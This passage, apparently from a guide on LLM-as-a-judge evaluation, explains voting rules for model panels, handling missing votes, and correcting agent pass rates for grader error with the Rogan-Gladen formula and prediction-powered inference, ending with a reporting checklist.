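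Because the models were too lenient, Jain and colleagues tried a **minority veto**, in which a comment fails if at least four models call it invalid. Fail recall rose to 30.9%, with a pass recall of 95.5%. If 75 of 1,000 comments were invalid, the veto would catch 23 of them and wrongly reject 42 valid ones, so only about a third of its rejections would be right.

The veto does better at estimating a pass rate. In the same example, it passes 93.5% of comments when 92.5% are valid, because the 42 false fails offset most of the 52 false passes. That accuracy depends on the mix of valid and invalid comments, and it is weak evidence that any particular verdict is right.

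The researchers also chose the threshold of four using human labels, so another task may need a different number. One strict model can also do better than a panel. Gemini 2.5 Pro alone caught 53.5% of invalid comments and passed 83.8% of valid ones, for a balanced accuracy of 68.7%, compared with 63.2% for the veto.

The choice of rule should depend on how much harm each error would do. For A4, where a false pass could expose somebody's salary, the firm could send a summary to a human reviewer if even one model flags a disclosure. For A2, the same rule might create more review work than the errors justify.

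### When a vote is missing

A voting rule also has to deal with unusable replies, which made up 9.7% of the verdicts in Jain and colleagues' study. Each rule contains a default for them, much like the default for missing evidence. With 14 models, the rules could work as follows:

| Votes received | Pass needs 8 "valid" votes | Fail needs 4 "invalid" votes | Majority of votes received |
|---|---|---|---|
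| 7 valid, 2 invalid, 5 missing | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| 0 valid, 3 invalid, 11 missing | Fail | Pass | Fail |

The first rule, the majority rule that Jain and colleagues used, counts a missing vote as a vote against the comment, so it can fail a comment that most of the responding models accepted. The veto counts a missing vote as a vote in favour, so it can pass a comment that every responding model rejected.

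These defaults had a large effect on the results. The researchers used each rule to estimate the share of valid comments from each of six models. With the original data, the majority rule was off by up to 14.8 percentage points. They then repaired many of the unusable replies, for instance by treating "incorrect" as "invalid" and matching comments whose text differed slightly. This reduced the missing votes to 3.5% and the largest error to 4.8 points. Much of the original error therefore came from formatting rather than the models' judgment.

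The missing votes hardly affected the veto, whose largest error after the repairs was 2.8 points. But more than 92% of these comments were valid, so counting a missing vote as a vote in favour was usually right. On a task where most outputs fail, doing the same would cause many false passes.

An evaluator can avoid relying on either default by rerunning the grader when a reply is unusable and requiring a minimum number of votes. If there are still too few votes, the verdict should be "unknown".

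### Disagreement as a warning

A panel can also show which verdicts people should check. The table gives the full results of the comparison in *FinResearchBench II* between three financial analysts and three models (GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview). Each item pairs a report with one criterion.

| | Analysts unanimous | Analysts split | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models unanimous | 2,867 | 569 | 3,436 |
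| Models split | 245 | 371 | 616 |
| Total | 3,112 | 940 | 4,052 |

The analysts disagreed on 60% of the items where the models disagreed, compared with 17% of the items where the models agreed. But the models agreed on 569 of the 940 items where the analysts disagreed, so flagging only the items where models disagree misses most of the items where analysts do.

Both panels were unanimous on 2,867 of the 4,052 items, and they gave opposite verdicts on only 38 of those. Their majority verdicts differed on about 390 of all the items, and at least one panel was split on nearly all of these. If the firm reviewed only the items on which the models disagreed, it would read 15% of the total and find 39% of those on which the analysts disagreed.

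The researchers also used agreement to select criteria, keeping only those on which the three models were unanimous for all ten reports on the same question. Of the 14,450 candidates, 25.5% passed. This filter probably removed many sound criteria, because the models were unanimous on only 85% of the items in the test above. If that rate applied independently to each report, only 19% would pass all ten, even if all the criteria were equally clear. The firm should rewrite an assertion if the models disagree on it repeatedly, but it shouldn't discard one over a single disagreement in ten outputs.

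A panel of models can also miss a legitimate reading. Nagl describes a study by Akarajaradwong and colleagues (2026) of Thai bar exam essays, in which three examiners disagreed about a matter the grading rules didn't cover. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores in or near the range of the majority reading, and none reproduced the minority reading, although it was defensible. Adding more models to that panel wouldn't have revealed the minority reading, so the firm should also have an accountant check a sample of the verdicts on which its models agree.

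## Correcting and reporting the pass rate

Once the firm has measured how often its grader errs, it can correct the pass rate for those errors. In the earlier table of 200 verdicts, the grader passed 89% of the assertions although only 80% held. Collecting the terms in *x*, the true rate, in the earlier equation for the reported (or observed) pass rate gives

observed rate = (1 − fail recall) + *x* × (pass recall + fail recall − 1)

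and solving for *x* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed rate + fail recall − 1) / (pass recall + fail recall − 1)

A grader with a pass recall of 97.5% and a fail recall of 45% wrongly passes 55% of the assertions that should fail. If it passes 89% of one agent's assertions, that agent's true pass rate is (0.89 − 0.55) / (0.975 − 0.55) = 80%. If it passes 85% of a second agent's assertions, that agent's true rate is (0.85 − 0.55) / (0.975 − 0.55), or about 71%. The correction widens the gap between the agents from 4 points to about 9.

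Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues applied it to model graders in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). They simulated a grader with 90% pass recall and 70% fail recall. For most values of the true pass rate, 95% confidence intervals based on the raw pass rate almost never contained the true value, while intervals based on the corrected rate contained it about 95% of the time.

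The formula divides by Youden's J, so any error in the observed pass rate is divided by J too. A one-point error becomes 2.4 points when J is 0.425 and ten points when J is 0.1. If J is zero, the grader passes the same share of outputs whatever the true rate is, so the true rate can't be recovered from its verdicts.

The formula can also give impossible answers. The ledger grader should pass between 55% of assertions (if none hold) and 97.5% (if all do). If it passed only 50% of a new batch, the corrected rate would be −12%. Izbicki, Diniz and Bastos note in *Sensitivity and specificity in prevalence studies* (2020) that negative estimates are common in practice. An estimate slightly below zero may be due to sampling error, but one far below zero suggests that the recalls don't apply to the new batch.

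### What happens to the default rule

The formula only handles passes and fails, so the firm has to count each "unknown" as one or the other before using it. This choice affects the corrected rate less than the raw rate. In the earlier example, Agent X had 70 supported outputs, 10 contradicted and 20 silent, and the accountant found that the assertion held in 80 of the 100.

| Default for silent outputs | Observed rate | Pass recall | Fail recall | Corrected rate |
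|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fail | 70% | 86.25% | 95% | 80% |
| Pass | 90% | 100% | 50% | 80% |

Both defaults give the same corrected pass rate because the recalls are measured with the default already applied. This works on new outputs only if the firm uses the same default as in the labelled sample and evidence is missing as often as it was in that sample, both when the assertion holds and when it doesn't. If a logging fault deletes half of next month's transcripts, the old recalls no longer apply. To label the cases with missing evidence correctly, the accountant also needs another way to find out whether the assertion holds.

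### Carrying the labels' uncertainty into the interval

The firm knows the recalls only from a sample, and the interval has to reflect that. Lee and colleagues use this approximation:

variance = [*P*(1 − *P*)/*n* + (1 − *x*)² *F*(1 − *F*)/*m*₀ + *x*² *R*(1 − *R*)/*m*₁] / J²

Here *P* is the observed rate among *n* graded assertions, *x* is the corrected rate, *F* is fail recall measured on *m*₀ labelled failures, and *R* is pass recall measured on *m*₁ labelled passes.

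Suppose the grader passes 89% of 2,000 new assertions, and the firm corrects that rate using the recalls estimated from its 200 human labels. The corrected rate has a standard error of 4.7 points, so its 95% interval runs from 71% to 89%. An interval that ignored the grader's errors would run from 87.6% to 90.4% and miss the true rate of 80%.

The 40 labelled failures account for 63% of the variance, the 160 labelled passes for 25%, and the 2,000 new verdicts for only 12%. Grading more outputs would therefore barely help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the margin of error from 9.2 points either side to 8.6.

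A corrected rate can be very imprecise when error rates were measured on a small sample, as a medical example shows. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, corrected a survey in which 5.3% of 225 pregnant participants tested positive for HIV. The corrected figure was 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. About four fifths of the variance came from uncertainty in the test's specificity (the equivalent of fail recall), which an earlier study had measured on only 32 people without HIV.

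Like the earlier intervals for fail recall, the variance formula treats assertions as independent. The bootstrap, a method that resamples the data, can allow for failures that cluster in the same run:

1. Draw labelled runs at random, with replacement, until there are as many as in the original sample, and recalculate both recalls.
2. Do the same with the newly graded runs and recalculate the observed rate.
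3. Apply the correction.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the middle 95% of the results.

If two agents did the same tasks, the firm should draw tasks and keep both agents' results for each one. Neither method allows for mistakes in the human labels, which Lee and colleagues treat as correct. The firm can check how much this matters by repeating the calculation with each accountant's labels.

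### When the human labels do better alone

The firm could also estimate the pass rate from the human labels alone. If the 200 labelled assertions are a random sample, the estimate is 80%, with a margin of error of 5.5 points. The corrected estimate, which uses the same labels plus 2,000 grader verdicts, has a wider margin of 9.2 points.

Lee and colleagues worked out when the correction beats human labels alone. If both of a judge's recalls are equal and it can grade unlimited outputs, each recall must exceed about 85% when half the outputs are good, and about 89% when 80% of them are good. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two chatbots' answers, was accurate enough, but GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on another benchmark, AlpacaEval.

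The correction does poorly here because it uses the labels only to measure recalls and ignores the pass rate they show directly. **Prediction-powered inference** (PPI) starts from that pass rate. Its refined version, PPI++, estimates

true rate = human pass rate + λ × (grader's pass rate on new outputs − grader's pass rate on labelled outputs)

The weight λ controls how much the grader's verdicts affect the estimate. At λ = 0, only the human labels count, and at λ = 1 the formula is ordinary PPI. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the value that minimises the estimate's variance, which is 0.63 for the ledger data. If the grader passed 91% of the new assertions, compared with 89% of the labelled ones, the estimate would be 80% + 0.63 × 2 points = 81.3%.

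The table compares the methods on the 200 labels and 2,000 new verdicts.

| Method | Estimate and margin | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pass rate | 89% ± 1.4 | The grader's errors cancel out |
| Human labels alone | 80% ± 5.5 | The labelled outputs are a random sample of those the firm wants to measure |
| Rogan and Gladen's correction | 80% ± 9.2 | Both recalls are the same on labelled and new outputs |
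| PPI | 80% ± 5.0 | Same as for human labels alone |
| PPI++ | 80% ± 4.7 | Same as for human labels alone |

Chen and colleagues prove that, in large samples, PPI has a smaller variance than the correction when the labelled outputs are a random subset. The gain over human labels alone is still small here, since adding the grader's 2,000 verdicts with PPI++ improves the estimate about as much as adding 73 human labels would.

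PPI depends more heavily on the random sample than Rogan and Gladen's formula does. Suppose a new version of the agent meets 90% of its assertions, and the grader's recalls stay the same. The grader then passes 93.25% of them. Rogan and Gladen's formula corrects this to 90%, but PPI with the old labels subtracts the old 9-point excess and gives 84%. A labelled sample with extra failures causes the same problem for PPI unless the firm reweights it. Rogan and Gladen's formula can use such a sample if the added failures are as hard to spot as real ones.

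The firm should also settle its sampling plan before it starts labelling. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work in this area assumes a sampling scheme that doesn't depend on earlier human verdicts. If the accountants choose what to label next based on the results so far, they need one of the newer methods designed for that.

### When error rates differ between systems

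Using one set of recalls for two agents reduces the labeling needed, but it can make equally good agents appear to differ. Suppose a second agent also meets 80% of its assertions, but its failures are easier to see, so the grader catches 60% of them instead of 45%. The grader passes 86% of the second agent's assertions. Correcting that rate with the first agent's recalls gives 73% instead of the true 80%. The correction widens the apparent gap between the two agents from 3 points to 7.

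*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this on exam questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered the questions. A judge then read each model's reasoning, without the final answer, and decided whether it led to the correct answer.

On biology questions, the judge Gemma 4 31B had a pass recall of 97.5% for Qwen's answers but 74.6% for Gemma 3's. Its fail recall was 55.3% for Qwen and 43.5% for Gemma 3. The table shows Gemma 3's apparent lead in points.

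| Method | Estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Raw verdicts | −11.5 | −16.5 to −6.3 |
| Correction, with Qwen's recalls for both | −21.8 | −34.1 to −11.7 |
| Correction, with each model's own recalls | −6.6 | −64.1 to +34.6 |
| PPI++, with each model's own labels | +13.7 | +4.2 to +22.4 |

The shared correction gave the wrong model a larger lead than the raw verdicts did, and its interval excluded the true difference. Using separate recalls removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only PPI++ put the right model ahead, but it overstated the lead, and with twice as many labels its interval (8.2 to 18.5) excluded the true difference.

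Part of the judge's low pass recall may come from the labels. The judge had to assess the reasoning, but Fiedler's reference was whether the final answer was correct. If the judge rejected a right answer because the reasoning was poor, that counted as a false fail. The two models may have differed in how often they reached right answers through poor reasoning. The cause hardly matters for the correction, since the recalls differed between the two models either way.

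Fiedler recommends reporting J for each system and the difference in J between systems, with an interval for the difference. Even if that interval includes zero, sharing one correction between the systems can be misleading. On mathematics questions, the same judge's J differed by only 0.03 between the models, and the interval included zero. But the shared correction put Gemma 3 behind by 5.7 points (interval −10.6 to −1.0), when it was actually 0.3 points ahead.

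### Jain and colleagues' regression

An extension of the shared correction estimates a new system's pass rate without human labels for that system. Jain and colleagues had 14 models write feedback on student programs and grade one another's feedback, which produced 196 observed pass rates. Each rate should follow the equation at the start of this section. The 42 unknowns are a true pass rate for each writer and two recalls for each grader. Jain and colleagues search for values that reproduce the 196 rates while staying close to the human results for any writers whose feedback people have labelled.

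Without labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, because either good feedback or lenient graders could produce a high pass rate. Labels for one writer reduced the error to about that of the best voting rule, and labels for five reduced it to 1.2 points on the writer left out. Labelling five of the writers had taken about 200 hours.

The 1.2-point "maximum error" is a weaker guarantee than the term suggests. Jain and colleagues took the largest error among the writers left out and averaged it over every choice of labelled writers. With five of the six labelled, only one writer is left out each time, so the figure is an average of six single errors. Five of the writers also had very similar true pass rates, between 92.8% and 95.4%, while the sixth, GPT-4, had 86.5%. Guessing that each writer matched the average of the other five would have been wrong by 2.3 points on average, though by 7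 for GPT-4.

The regression assumes that a grader's recalls are the same for every writer. Jain and colleagues call this a strong assumption and acknowledge that a grader's ability to spot bad feedback may depend on who wrote it. Their low error shows that the assumption did little harm among these six writers. But it can fail badly elsewhere, as shown by Fiedler's biology results and by the GPT-4o judge that overrated some web agents far more than others. Before relying on the regression for a new agent, the firm should label a random sample of that agent's outputs and check whether the predicted rate falls within the interval from those labels.

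### Tasks that require every assertion

Many evaluations pass a task only if every assertion passes, so small grader error rates compound. Suppose a task has ten assertions and the grader's errors are independent. With the recalls above, a fully correct output passes with probability 0.975¹⁰ (about 0.78), and an output with one unmet assertion passes with probability 0.975⁹ × 0.55 (about 0.44).

| Unmet assertions | Chance that the output passes |
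|---|---|
| 0 | 78% |
| 1 | 44% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 14% |

A grader that correctly passes 97.5% of met assertions therefore rejects more than a fifth of perfect outputs. It would need a pass recall of about 99.5% to pass 95% of them.

The overall pass rate can be close to the true rate even when many of the passed outputs are faulty. If 60% of outputs are fully correct, 30% have one unmet assertion and 10% have two, the grader passes 62%, but a quarter of the outputs it passes have at least one unmet assertion.

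Real errors are probably not independent, because a confusing output may cause several at once. If the false fails all occurred on the same outputs, 97.5% of perfect outputs would pass instead of 78%. The firm should therefore measure recalls for the whole-task verdict directly, on outputs where people have checked every assertion.

Those recalls go out of date when the agent improves, because more of its failures may then have one unmet assertion instead of several. The grader catches 56% of failures with one unmet assertion and 75% of those with two, so its fail recall for the task would drop even if it judged each assertion as accurately as before.

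### What to report

A reader can't judge a pass rate without knowing how the evaluator produced it. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (2026), in *LLJ Cards*, list 45 questions for anyone who uses a model as a judge, from the intended audience to the harm that wrong results could do. Fiedler's shorter checklist covers the statistics. For a test of separate assertions, the firm needs to state at least the following (the entries are invented):

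| Item | Example for the ledger agent | Why the reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Grader version and prompt | Model identifier, date of access, settings and full prompt | Another model or prompt may be stricter |
| Evidence standard | A3 needs the command and its result; the agent's claim isn't enough | Shows what a pass means |
| Default rule | Unknown counts as a fail | Affects the raw rate and both recalls |
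| Share of unknowns | 2%, all on A3 | Shows how far the default could move the raw rate |
| Both recalls | Pass recall 156/160, fail recall 18/40, on randomly chosen outputs | Allows a correction and shows how uncertain it is |
| Human agreement | Two accountants agreed on 94% before discussion (kappa 0.81) | Shows how reliable the labels are |
| Number of runs | 500 agent runs with four assertions each, graded once | Separates variation in the agent from variation in the grader |
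| Result | 89% raw; 80% corrected with PPI++, 95% interval 75% to 85% | Keeps the grader's verdicts separate from the estimate |

The firm should report the recalls as counts as well as percentages. If it compares agents, it should report the recalls for each agent and say whether it applied the same correction to all of them.

For the first item, Peng and colleagues set a useful example. They publish their prompts and inference settings and, for closed models, the provider's identifier and the access date. They describe their ranking as a snapshot of the systems on those dates. The firm can go further and publish the labelled verdicts, with client details removed, so that readers who prefer another default or correction can recalculate the result.
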